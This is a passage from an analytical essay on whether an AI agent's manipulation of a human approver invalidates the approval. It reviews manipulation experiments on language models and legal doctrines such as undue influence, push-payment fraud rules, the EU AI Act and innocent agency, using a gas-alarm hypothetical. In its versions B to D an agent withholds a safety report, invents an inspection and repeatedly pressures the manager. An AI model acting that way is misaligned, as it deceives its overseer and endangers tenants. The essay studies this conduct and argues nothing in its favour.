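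The list of tactics therefore had little effect on how often people switched. In the financial decisions, it seemed to make people more suspicious, since 28.9% of participants whose agent had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose agent had only the objective. Most people in both groups still described their agent as helpful.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of its Gemini 3 Pro model. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers instructed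 the model to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations and not to invent information or deceive in the rest.

The table shows how many people who initially leaned the other way switched to the favoured side. The odds ratios in brackets compare the odds of switching with those in the card group, so 3.05 means about three times the odds.

| Topic | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model told to manipulate |
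|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

Telling the model to manipulate had a clear additional effect only for supplements. On the other topics, the differences between the two versions of the model are small enough to be chance, as is the difference between the cards and the goal-only model for supplements. Participants' behaviour changed less than their opinions. After choosing a fund strategy, they could stake a small bonus on it. About 52% of the card group did so, compared with 60% and 62% of the two groups that had talked to the model.

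Some of this influence was presumably legitimate. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate people who changed their minds for good reasons from people the model manipulated. They also cite 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that supplying many facts was one of the main things that made AI persuasive. Unlike the cards, a conversation lets people ask questions, and that alone could explain part of the gap.

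Akbulut and colleagues also used an AI judge to count eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and false urgency. The cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, yet the two versions changed similar numbers of people's minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. An investigator who finds alarming language in version D therefore has evidence of how the agent behaved, but only weak evidence that the language influenced the manager.

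Leaving out a relevant document was not one of the eight cues, so the agent in version B could have scored zero. The judge was also unreliable on borderline examples, where it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

Following *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between harm from the process of persuasion and harm from its outcome. Manipulation interferes with a person's reasoning even if it doesn't change what they do. The omission in version B therefore wronged the manager even if it made no difference to the tenants.

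### What the experiments leave unknown about ordinary agents

In both studies, the researchers gave every manipulative system a goal and hid it from the participants. The results show what such a system can do to people, but not how often an agent with ordinary instructions would try to manipulate them. The closest evidence comes from a side experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, in which the model talked to simulated users. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of responses when the model's only instruction was to help the user decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when it had instructions to manipulate. The last two figures are more than double the rates with real people, so using simulated users may have inflated the 1.9% as well.

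The results for Sabour and colleagues' helpful agent are harder to interpret. People also switched to harmful options after talking to it, and the researchers suspect that biases in the model may have contributed. The study had no group that made the decisions without AI, so it is impossible to tell how many would have switched anyway.

An ordinary deployed agent may fall between a neutral helper and a system with a hidden goal. The company that runs the flats might tell its agent to reduce false alarms and never mention this to the facilities manager. The goal is then hidden from the manager, although nobody has told the agent to persuade anyone. Neither study tested whether such an agent would start leaving out reports that an alarm is sound. The participants were also choosing for themselves in invented situations, while a manager decides on behalf of tenants and may know the building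 well enough to be suspicious. Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced with more capable ones, which could be better at steering people or better at refusing to.

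## Whether manipulation makes an approval invalid

A patient who agrees to an operation waives their own right not to be cut. If the surgeon lied about the risks, the patient was both deceived and harmed, and can say that the consent was invalid. When the facilities manager agreed to switch off the gas alarm, they were using authority the company had given them over a building where other people sleep, not waiving a right of their own.

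Whether the agent manipulated the manager affects whether the company can say that it never properly authorised the action, and whether the manager deserves blame. It does not settle the broader question of who owes the tenants £300,000, because the tenants never consented to anything. They would still have had their claim if the approval had been valid, because the manager had no power to waive their right to safety. An approval is vitiated if the way it was obtained removes or weakens its legal or moral force. Most of the law on this concerns contracts and gifts, so it applies to a click on an approval screen only by analogy.

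### Lies, threats and misplaced trust

English law lets people undo a contract because of misrepresentation, duress or undue influence. Young (2026) explains in *When chatbots mislead* that misrepresentation requires a false statement, by one party or its representative, that induces the other party to enter the contract. Silence is not usually enough, but a half-truth can be. Duress began as a rule about physical violence and now covers other illegitimate threats.

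Undue influence is harder to define. The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. It combined eight appeals, most of them by wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. When the banks tried to take the homes, the wives argued that their husbands had obtained their signatures improperly. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, said that courts must look at how the intention to sign came about. One improper method is open pressure. Another is abusing a relationship of trust, which may involve no threats or persuasion because the trusting person goes along with whatever the other proposes.

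The person who alleges undue influence has to prove it. But if a wife shows that she trusted her husband with her finances, and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the court can infer undue influence unless someone provides a satisfactory one. Understanding the transaction does not rule out undue influence, since a person can know what they are signing and still not be deciding freely. Lord Nicholls also wanted the law to recognise that a husband may mislead his wife "wittingly or unwittingly", which is helpful when a machine does the misleading.

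The bank could lose its security even though it had usually done nothing wrong and knew nothing of what had gone on at home. Under *Etridge*, a bank is on notice of the risk whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, and it must then take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the practical implications. It doesn't have to investigate the marriage. Normally it can rely on a solicitor's confirmation that the wife has had proper advice, but if it knows she hasn't, it lends at its own risk. The wives' lawyers had argued that such advice was often a charade and that the banks knew it.

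A company relies on its manager's approval much as a bank relies on a wife's signature. By analogy, the company could rely on an approval if it had taken reasonable steps to make it meaningful, but not if it knew its managers were clicking through sixty requests a morning. No English court appears to have applied *Etridge* in this way. The comparison is imperfect because the bank was an outsider to the marriage, while the company chose the agent and had it make recommendations to its own manager.

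### Deceived about the act, or about the reasons for it

American lawyers distinguish fraud in the factum from fraud in the inducement. An example of the first is tricking someone into signing a guarantee they believe is a delivery receipt, so that they never decide to guarantee anything. In fraud in the inducement, the person does decide to give the guarantee, but for a bad reason, such as a lie about the borrower's finances.

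Fraud about the nature of a document can make the transaction void, meaning it never had legal effect, even against innocent people who relied on it. English courts rarely accept this argument, and they do not accept it from somebody who signed carelessly. Fraud about the reasons for signing it normally makes the transaction voidable, so it remains valid until the deceived person chooses to set it aside.

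In versions B, C and D of the gas alarm case, the manager knew that approving would switch off the alarm. The agent withheld a report in B, invented an inspection in C and kept asking in D, but these tactics affected the manager's reasons for approving. The case would be different if a button labelled "acknowledge alert" had disabled the alarm. Approval screens produce similar cases. For instance, a user who approves a request to run setup.py knows that a file will run but not what it will do. A court would probably say that the user intended to run the file, although that seems an incomplete description of what they agreed to.

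Setting an approval aside also achieves less than setting a contract aside. A court can cancel a mortgage and return the house. The company can switch the alarm back on, but it can't undo the harm to three people who have already breathed the gas.

### A false statement with no speaker

Young writes that the traditional principles of misrepresentation law depend on human intention and agency, and that autonomous AI systems challenge both. English law treats a false statement as fraudulent if the speaker knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, negligent if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for believing it, and innocent if the speaker had such grounds. In version C, the agent wrote that an engineer had inspected the alarm. Nobody at the company or the developer knew of the sentence before the manager read it, so there is no human belief to examine.

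Even an innocent misrepresentation can be a ground for setting a contract aside, so one can conclude that a false inspection report made the manager's approval invalid without deciding whether the agent lied. The speaker's state of mind matters more when the victim wants damages, and most of all when they allege fraud. To hold a person liable for the false report, one would have to look at what people knew earlier, such as whether the developer had seen the agent invent inspections during testing and released it anyway.

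It is hard to say whether the agent's misleading statement counts as the company's or the developer's. If it counts as the company's, the company misled its own manager and can hardly disown the approval because it deceived itself. If it counts as the developer's, the company can complain about an outside party, but the manager was not making a contract with the developer when they approved the action.

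### Bank customers tricked into paying

Courts and regulators have dealt at length with authorised push payment fraud, in which people approve a harmful action because somebody deceived them. A criminal persuades a bank's customer to send money to an account the criminal controls. The customer makes the payment personally, passes the security checks and often confirms the payment when the bank asks.

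In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered a fraud against Fiona Philipp, a Barclays customer. In 2018 a man claiming to work for the financial regulator convinced her and her husband that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". A police officer visited to warn them that she believed this was a fraud, but they refused to cooperate with her. Philipp then went to her branch twice and sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each payment, and she confirmed it each time. The police later alerted the bank, which froze the account, and the couple tried to persuade its staff to release another £250,000.

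Philipp argued that Barclays should not have carried out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The court unanimously rejected this. Her lawyers said that she had not "really" intended to pay criminals, but Lord Leggatt replied that an intention is just as real when it rests on a false belief, even if someone else's lie caused that belief. He also called it misleading to say that fraud "vitiates" consent, if that means the consent no longer exists. Fraud gives the victim a right to set the transaction aside against the fraudster, but not against an innocent bank.

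Earlier cases had required banks to make inquiries when a customer's human representative, such as a company director, appeared to be stealing from the account. Lord Leggatt explained them as cases about authority. A company that lets a director sign cheques does not authorise the director to steal from it, so a dishonest instruction is not really the company's. *Tacking fraud* (2026) explains that, since *Philipp*, this duty still arises only when particular circumstances put the bank on inquiry, and banks have no general duty to investigate. The facilities manager is also a representative, but an honest one, so on this reasoning the manager's approval probably counts as the company's own decision, however badly the agent misled the manager.

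The court left one possible exception open. In an Australian case from 1978, a judge had said that a bank should hold back if it knows something the customer doesn't, and a reasonable banker would realise that the customer would not want to go ahead if they knew it too. Lord Leggatt did not decide whether that test was correct, but said it might be right for a bank with a reliable police tip-off to alert the customer before paying. The exception would not have helped Philipp with her two payments, because at that stage she knew everything about them that Barclays knew. It fits version B well, because the agent had a report that the manager had never seen, and hardly any manager would want a gas alarm switched off if they knew an inspector had just found it in working order.

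*Philipp* is a limited guide to the gas alarm case. Philipp lost her own money, whereas the manager's mistake injured other people. Barclays also had no part in the deception, whereas the agent that misled the manager was also the system that would carry out the instruction. The rule that protects innocent parties is a poor defence for a company whose own software misled the person giving approval, unless the company can show that it was innocent in a stronger sense than not knowing about the deception.

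### Moving the loss without changing the rule

Lord Leggatt said that whether banks should refund the victims was a question for regulators and Parliament. Parliament had answered it in a statute that became law two weeks before the judgment. The resulting rule took effect on 7 October 2024. Under the terms in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the victim's bank must refund the money, normally within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money then reimburses the victim's bank for half of the refund. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 and cut it after parts of the banking industry objected.

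A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was party to the fraud or was grossly negligent. It may also deduct up to £100 and reject claims that arrive more than 13 months after the last payment. Neither the negligence exception nor the deduction applies to vulnerable customers. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, whether the criminal deceived them about who would receive the money or what it was for. It excludes ordinary disputes with a genuine seller and international payments, so it would not have helped Philipp.

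Under the rule, the customer's instruction is still valid and the bank was still right to carry it out. The rule changed who bears the loss. Half now falls on the bank that gave the criminal an account, even though that bank had no dealings with the victim. A legislature could similarly make deployers or developers compensate people harmed by an approval, such as the tenants, without first deciding whether the approval was valid.

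The results so far are fairly good. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims in the rule's first 18 months, to March 2026. That figure slightly understates how well the rule works, because the total lost includes sums above the cap and below the £100 deduction. Banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. But nearly a third of all claims fell outside the rule.

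Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, covers these frauds more broadly. The share of all losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%, though banks differed widely. Losses in the rule's first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year, compared with extra costs to the industry of £44 million to £56 million. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and could not measure how much of the fall the rule caused. But the falls were largest at the firms with the most fraud beforehand, as one would expect if the new incentive was working.

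UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that refunds are "not stopping fraud" and reports that losses rose by 19% in 2025. It counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happens. This difference may explain the 2025 figures, because victims of investment scams can take a long time to notice. But losses rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), and Frontier Economics' data stop too early to show whether the improvement lasted. The regulator planned to consult on changes in December 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

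These figures also bear on the worry that people will stop checking if they don't have to pay for their mistakes. The regulator sees no sign that customers have become significantly less careful. But Frontier Economics cites a survey in which only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and people can't grow careless because of a protection they don't know about. A facilities manager would probably know the company's policy on blame well, so the customers' behavior is weak evidence of how approvers would behave.

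The British government has asked how its payment rules on consent and liability should adapt when AI agents make payments on people's behalf, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments*.

### What the EU prohibits

The EU AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025 and covers any AI system, not only those in the high-risk class. For the ban to apply, all of the following must be true:

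1. Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

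The words "or the effect" were not in the original proposal for the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that they extend the ban to cases where nobody intended the distortion. This removes much, though perhaps not all, of the difficulty about the agent's state of mind, since a developer could still argue that a technique nobody chose is not "purposefully" manipulative. The word "deceptive" is the safer basis for applying the ban to version C.

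The harm may also fall on another person, so the ban can apply when an agent deceives a manager and the tenants suffer. Contract law handles such cases badly. In an EU country, version C would have a good chance of meeting the conditions. Version B might meet them too, but only if the manager would have refused after reading the missing report. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined, but the article does not void the manager's approval or determine whether the manager is to blame.

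### Does an invalid approval excuse the approver?

An approver who has been manipulated might defend themselves like this:

1. A valid approval requires adequate information and freedom.
2. Manipulation takes these away.
3. So a manipulated approval is invalid.
4. So the approver is not responsible for the harm.

The opening premise is false if a valid approval is one that the recipient can act on. Philipp had neither good information nor, arguably, much freedom, but her bank could still act on her instruction. The premise is much more plausible if a valid approval is one that makes it fair to hold the approver to the decision.

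Manipulation does not always work, so it does not always take away information or freedom. In Google DeepMind's experiment, about a third of the people who talked about investments with a model told to manipulate them did not switch to the fund it promoted. A manager may also have barely noticed the agent's warnings and approved the action for their own reasons. In that case, the agent still behaved badly, but it did not cause the approval.

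If manipulation produced the approval, it is reasonable to call the approval vitiated. In law, this would usually make it voidable rather than void, and the right to complain would be against whoever was responsible for the manipulation.

Even if deception makes an approval invalid, it doesn't follow that the approver is innocent. Suppose that in March the manager caught the agent inventing an inspection of a lift, didn't take it seriously and told nobody. In June the agent invents the inspection of the gas alarm, and the manager believes it. The June approval results from deception, but the manager had good reason to distrust the agent's inspection reports and kept relying on them. They are responsible for that earlier carelessness, much as a drunk driver is responsible for having started to drink, even if they could no longer control the car by the time of the crash.

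The British refund rule works similarly. Every claimant was deceived, so deception alone can't determine who gets a refund. The bank looks at how the customer behaved, including whether they ignored warnings, and only gross negligence counts against them. That generous standard suits people who lost their own savings, but a stricter one seems right for someone whose job is to protect others.

Responsibility can also arise after the approval. Philipp claimed that Barclays should have tried to recover the money sooner, and the court let that claim proceed because it thought the facts needed fuller examination. If the manager learned the truth an hour after approving the action and left the alarm off until Monday, the agent's deception would not excuse the delay.

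An approver can be blameless even when the approval is valid, as the careful manager in version A was. The manager's blame therefore depends on how carefully they behaved before, during and after approving the action. Manipulation affects this blame by changing what a careful person could have noticed.

### The missing report, the false inspection and the repeated request

Version C is the clearest case of an invalid approval, because the agent made a false statement about what the manager needed to know. Whether the manager was careless depends on how engineers get into the building. If they come and go without the manager's knowledge, the manager could reasonably rely on a plain statement that one had inspected the alarm, unless there had been earlier trouble of the kind described above. But if every engineer has to collect a key from the manager's office, the manager should have known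 that nobody had come.

In version B, everything on the screen may have been true. Ordinary contract law does not usually treat silence as misrepresentation, but presenting only the evidence for a fault is close to telling a half-truth. *Etridge* is a better comparison. Lord Nicholls said there that a husband owes his wife candour when she leaves the major financial decisions to him, and the manager relied on the agent to read the records in much the same way. The approval is invalid if the omitted report would have changed the manager's mind. If the manager would have approved anyway, because the alarm had gone off three times that week and everybody was sick of it, the omission did not affect the decision and the manager seems much more blameworthy.

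Version D is the weakest case for invalidity. The manager had the same information at the fifth request as at the first and could have refused again. Repetition is not a threat, and the agent had no power to punish anyone. Even exaggerated warnings may not be enough to invalidate the approval, since Lord Nicholls thought some hyperbole natural when a husband describes his hopes and fears for the business. The answer changes if a warning stated something false, because version D would then contain a misrepresentation like the one in C. It also changes if the company disciplined managers who left requests open. The pressure would then be real, but the company would have little ground to challenge an approval it had pressured the manager into giving.

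Without either of those facts, the manager in version D may be more to blame than the manager in B or C. Someone who approves just to stop the messages, while still thinking an engineer should check the alarm, is knowingly risking other people's safety.

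## Innocent agency and the approver as someone else's instrument

In version F of the gas alarm case, a person secretly set up the AI agent to obtain the manager's approval. If that person wanted to hurt the tenants, a court could acquit the manager and convict that person as though they had switched off the alarm by hand. The criminal-law doctrine of innocent agency allows this by treating someone who causes an unwitting person to do a criminal act as having committed the act themselves. The "agent" in the doctrine's name is a human being, here the manager, so "intermediary" is a less confusing word.

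### Acting through someone who does not know

A prosecutor who relies on the doctrine has to prove three things:

1. The defendant had the guilty mind that the crime requires.
2. The intermediary did the act without that guilty mind.
3. The defendant caused the intermediary to do it.

The classic example is *R v Michael* (1840). Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby son, who was living with a nurse. She gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, said it was medicine and told her to give him a teaspoonful every night. The nurse thought the boy didn't need medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave him a fatal dose. Michael argued that the other child had caused the death. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael*, the court regarded that child as an involuntary agent and treated the case as if Michael had given the poison herself.

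The idea appears much earlier in *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573), where a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their daughter. He was guilty of murdering the daughter, and his wife was innocent. Neither his plan nor Michael's worked as intended, and Michael's nurse decided to ignore her instructions. Both poisoners were still guilty, because in each case the person who gave the poison didn't understand what they were doing.

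The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) proposed putting the doctrine into an English statute. The government accepted the recommendations but will not implement them, according to the Law Commission's *Assisting and Encouraging Crime/ Participating in Crime* page, so the old cases still apply. The proposal is still a useful statement of the elements. The defendant must intend to cause somebody to do the act, but not necessarily the person who does it. In one example, a man writes to his nine-year-old nephew telling him to burn down a cricket pavilion. The boy's younger brother does it instead, and the uncle is still guilty. Likewise, the person behind version F would not need to know which manager was on duty.

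American law has similar rules. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, covers a person who has the state of mind the offence requires and causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to commit the criminal conduct. The federal statute, 18 U.S.C. section 2(b), punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if they or somebody else did it directly. In *United States v. McGee* (2002), a drugs case, the Tenth Circuit explained that prosecutors must prove the defendant's guilty mind, but that the intermediary's intent is "immaterial". Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))*, causing an "indispensable element" of the offence is enough. An approval is such an element whenever the system will not act without one.

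The American statute is broader than the English doctrine because it can cover an outsider who causes an offence that only certain people can commit. Only a married person can commit bigamy, so the Law Commission thinks that a bachelor who tricks a married man into remarrying should not be guilty of it through innocent agency as the law stands. In *United States of America v. Alan Heyman* (1986), the Second Circuit described a fraud case under a statute that applied only to directors and employees of a federal agency. The intermediary was acquitted, but the man behind the scenes was guilty under section 2(b). The difference could matter for approvals because many safety duties fall only on a particular kind of person, such as a landlord. An outsider who tricked a landlord's manager into breaching one of these duties might escape that particular charge in England.

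### Using someone and helping someone

An accomplice helps or encourages another person to commit a crime, and is normally liable only if that other person is guilty. The Law Commission gives the example of someone who hands a heroin user a prepared syringe. If the user injects the drug and dies, the supplier is not an accomplice to the death, because injecting oneself is not a crime. Innocent agency avoids the need for another guilty person by treating the person who acts through someone else as the main offender.

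Innocent agency also requires a stronger causal link than accomplice liability does. A lookout can be guilty of robbery even if the robber would have succeeded alone. But if a nine-year-old has already decided to attack another child and his father only tells him to go ahead, the father has not caused the attack and cannot be guilty of it through innocent agency. In version F, if the manager had decided to switch off the alarm before the agent's request arrived, the person behind the agent would not have caused the approval, though they might be guilty of an attempt.

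An AI system can also encourage a person who knows what they are doing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. When he told his chatbot companion about the plan, it replied, "That's very wise." A human friend who said the same could have been an accomplice, but the chatbot could not because it is not a legal person. Chail knew what he was planning, so he was not an innocent intermediary.

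### Approving a payment

Innocent agency is harder to apply to payments than to poisoning, because theft requires the thief to "appropriate" property, which means treating it as one's own. In *R v Stringer* (1991), innocent employees processed payments on false invoices, and the Court of Appeal treated their acts as Stringer's own. In *R v Shuck* (1992), an innocent third party diverted large sums on a company officer's instructions. The court said the question was whether that person had exercised independent judgement, and approved the trial judge's advice to consider "who was calling the shots".

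A clerk who processes invoices exercises little judgement, but a company asks for a manager's approval because it wants the manager's judgement. This difference matters in later cases. According to the judgment in *R v Briggs*, on the National Archives website, someone who controls a charity's account and tells the bank to pay has appropriated the money, but someone who deceives an account holder into making the payment has not. In *R v Darroux* (2018), an employee submitted false claims to a payroll firm, which instructed the bank to pay. A textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018) reports that the court found her conduct "too far removed" from the bank account to count as appropriation.

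A person who uses an AI agent to trick a finance manager into approving a false invoice may therefore not be guilty of theft in English law, but would very probably be guilty of fraud. Fraud by false representation depends on the dishonest statement and the intention behind it, so who authorised the payment does not matter. The Fraud Act 2006 also covers statements submitted to a machine, with or without human involvement. Submitting the false invoice to the agent could complete the crime before the manager sees anything.

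### The person behind version F

This difficulty does not arise with the gas alarm, because crimes of injury do not require the offender to appropriate anything. The agent in version F is like the bottle of laudanum, and the manager is like the child who found it. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) gives a closer parallel. A cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the data behind an enemy's AI targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy's forces, unaware of this, use the system and strike civilians, as the specialist intended.

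Someone who secretly set up the agent is guilty of injuring the tenants only if their state of mind matches the crime. If they wanted the tenants to suffer serious harm, they could be guilty of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. Suppose instead they were a contractor tired of unpaid call-outs to false alarms. If they realised that gas might make somebody ill and went ahead anyway, they could be guilty of a lesser offence, which requires only that they foresaw some harm. If the danger never occurred to them, they would be guilty of neither offence, although tampering with the agent might itself be a computer crime.

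### No guilty mind in versions B to D

In versions B, C and D, the manager does not know that the alarm works. These cases resemble *R v Michael* in that the intermediary is innocent, but nobody behind the intermediary has a guilty mind, whereas the mother did.

The developer and the company are not in the mother's position, because neither was trying to act through the manager. The Law Commission gives the example of a man who leaves a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table, where his seven-year-old son picks it up and accidentally kills the postman. An earlier draft criminal code would have allowed innocent agency to cover such carelessness. The Commission changed its mind in 2007, because using somebody as an instrument implies intending them to act. The father might still be guilty of manslaughter, but on the ordinary ground that his own gross negligence killed the postman.

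That ordinary route is not available in the gas alarm case, because the tenants survived and England has no general offence of negligently injuring someone. Health and safety law contains narrower offences that might apply to the company.

The case against the developer would be stronger if an executive saw the agent invent inspections during testing, realised that somebody might get hurt, and released it anyway. Innocent agency would still not apply under the Law Commission's proposal, because the executive never intended anyone to silence a working alarm. The Model Penal Code appears to be broader, because it requires only the state of mind that the offence requires. Recklessness may therefore be enough for an offence of reckless injury, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the executive consciously took this kind of risk. An analysis on Just Security points out that the unpredictability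 of generative AI tends to protect developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge, and that its many lawful uses make it hard to prove they intended unlawful ones.

### People hired by AI agents

Krook extends the doctrine to people whom AI agents hire for physical jobs. A platform called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise such work. One agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona and hand him a cold Pepsi. In Krook's hypothetical, an agent planning a terrorist attack hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space and get tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, so each worker could be an innocent intermediary.

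The facilities manager has less excuse for ignorance than these workers. A person who buys a backpack for a stranger has no reason to ask what it is for, but the manager knows that the approval will silence a gas alarm, and it is the manager's job to decide whether that is safe.

Krook describes three scenarios in the introduction. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, such as "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. In the second, nobody can identify the user or establish what they wanted. In the third, a team of agents hires human workers, and perhaps no single participant knows the whole plan. The analysis also covers a user who deliberately bypasses the agent's safeguards to commit a crime, and a group of users who share control.

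For each of these five situations, Krook asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be criminally liable, which gives 20 answers. Only one is a clear yes, for the user who deliberately commits a crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew or intended, or on whether they were negligent. Krook finds no liability in the remaining nine.

This count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine negative answers concern the AI agent, which can't be guilty of anything in any scenario. Another concerns the unidentified user, who may well have committed a crime but whom the police cannot find. The pyramid scheme is the real gap, because it may involve no one with a guilty mind. A reader commenting on Krook's post *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated* guessed that a vague goal of this kind would be the most typical cause of such crimes. Versions B to D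 have the same structure. The company gives its agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by misleading or pressing an approver.

Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a prosecutor would not have to prove fault. Krook would also make it a separate offence to deliberately bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for large-scale public harm, and courts could infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian courts already can.

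The proposal for workers is the weakest of these. Workers usually know less than anyone else involved, and Krook observes that the police may be eager to blame them when no one else can be identified. Strict liability would encourage this, and an approver could easily end up in the same position. The Australian approach is more promising for versions B to D, because a company that keeps an agent running after repeated false inspection reports has shown something about its attitude to risk, even if no single employee knew all the facts.

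### Three proposals for closing the gap

Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal lawyer, set out three models of liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010):

- **Perpetration through another.** The AI system is the innocent intermediary, and the programmer or user who intended the crime is guilty of it.
- **Natural and probable consequences.** A programmer or user who did not intend the crime is liable if it was a consequence they should have foreseen.
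- **Direct liability.** The AI system itself is guilty if it meets every element of the offence, including the mental element.

The model of perpetration through another gives the right result in version F but adds little, because the law already treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. The developer in version C could be liable for natural and probable consequences if false inspection reports were a foreseeable fault. But this form of liability would punish carelessness, which is hard to justify for serious crimes that normally require intent or recklessness.

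Direct liability is the most controversial model. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) quote Hallevy's argument that the law already convicts corporations, which don't have minds in the ordinary sense either. They take the argument seriously for what they call "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does what would be a crime for a human and nobody can identify a culpable person. They think punishing the system might deter people and express society's condemnation, but they reject the idea because it would require radical legal changes, confuse people about what AI is and perhaps lead to demands for AI rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with broader civil liability, would bring most of the benefits.

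Krook also objects that punishing an agent is impractical. If a court punishes one copy, the user can start again in a new chat. If it punishes the whole model, it also shuts down all the copies that did nothing wrong. Convicting the building's agent would achieve very little for the tenants, and it might give the company another way to avoid blame.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a framework for using evidence about an AI system to judge the people behind it, without making the system a legal person. After the harm has occurred, they would examine three features of the system: its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. A graph of how people, companies and systems influenced one another would then help a court divide responsibility.

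In version C, this would point investigators to useful evidence, such as whether the agent tended to invent inspections when approval was in doubt, whether it predicted how managers would respond, and whether the developer had made it link every claimed inspection to a record. Missing safeguards are fairly direct evidence of human carelessness, because somebody decided what to build. The agent's tendencies and predictions are less reliable evidence of human fault, because an agent may pursue approvals relentlessly without anyone having wanted it to, and may predict something its developer never thought of. If a court treated the agent's apparent intent as the developer's, it could convict a person for a state of mind that nobody had. Prosecutors should have to show separately that the developer chose the behaviour or knew about it.

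Mukherjee and Chang also worry about blame falling on the nearest human. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A framework that looks beyond the last human to touch the system is therefore valuable, even if its proxies for intent don't work.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue for treating some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of a mental state. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said he had only been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had seemed serious. American statutes also recognise contracts made by electronic systems without human review.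 Gervais and Nay would similarly attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies responsible for it, without making the system a legal person.

This could help the tenants with a civil claim. A court could treat the false inspection report in version C as an intentional misstatement and attribute it to the company, without having to decide whether the agent meant to lie. English law would probably have to change first, since vicarious liability does not currently cover software.

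The argument is much weaker for serious crimes. Contract law holds people to their apparent intentions because others rely on them, whereas a conviction for intentionally injuring somebody punishes wickedness. Gervais and Nay correctly point out that criminal courts routinely infer intent from conduct, but those courts are inferring what the defendant actually intended. For AI cases, Gervais and Nay favour targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences, which would at least require some fault in a person's decision to deploy the system.

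### When the approver is also at fault

In version E, the agent supplied the report that the alarm was working, but the manager carelessly did not open it. Suppose that a dismissed contractor who wanted to injure the tenants had planned for this carelessness by setting up the agent to send the request at the busiest time of day, with the report buried among twenty attachments.

Under English law, the manager could be careless and still be an innocent intermediary. "Innocent" here means only that they lacked the mental state required for the crime, and a careless manager does not intend to injure anyone. The contractor could be guilty of intentionally causing serious harm, while the manager might still lose their job or face a negligence claim.

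The manager could be guilty of a lesser crime if they realised that the tenants might be hurt and approved anyway. The Law Commission calls such a person a "semi-innocent agent". In its example, a man gives someone a gun, says it is loaded with blanks, and encourages them to frighten a victim who has a weak heart. The gun contains live bullets, and the victim dies. The person who fired is guilty of manslaughter, and the man who supplied the gun can be guilty of murder.

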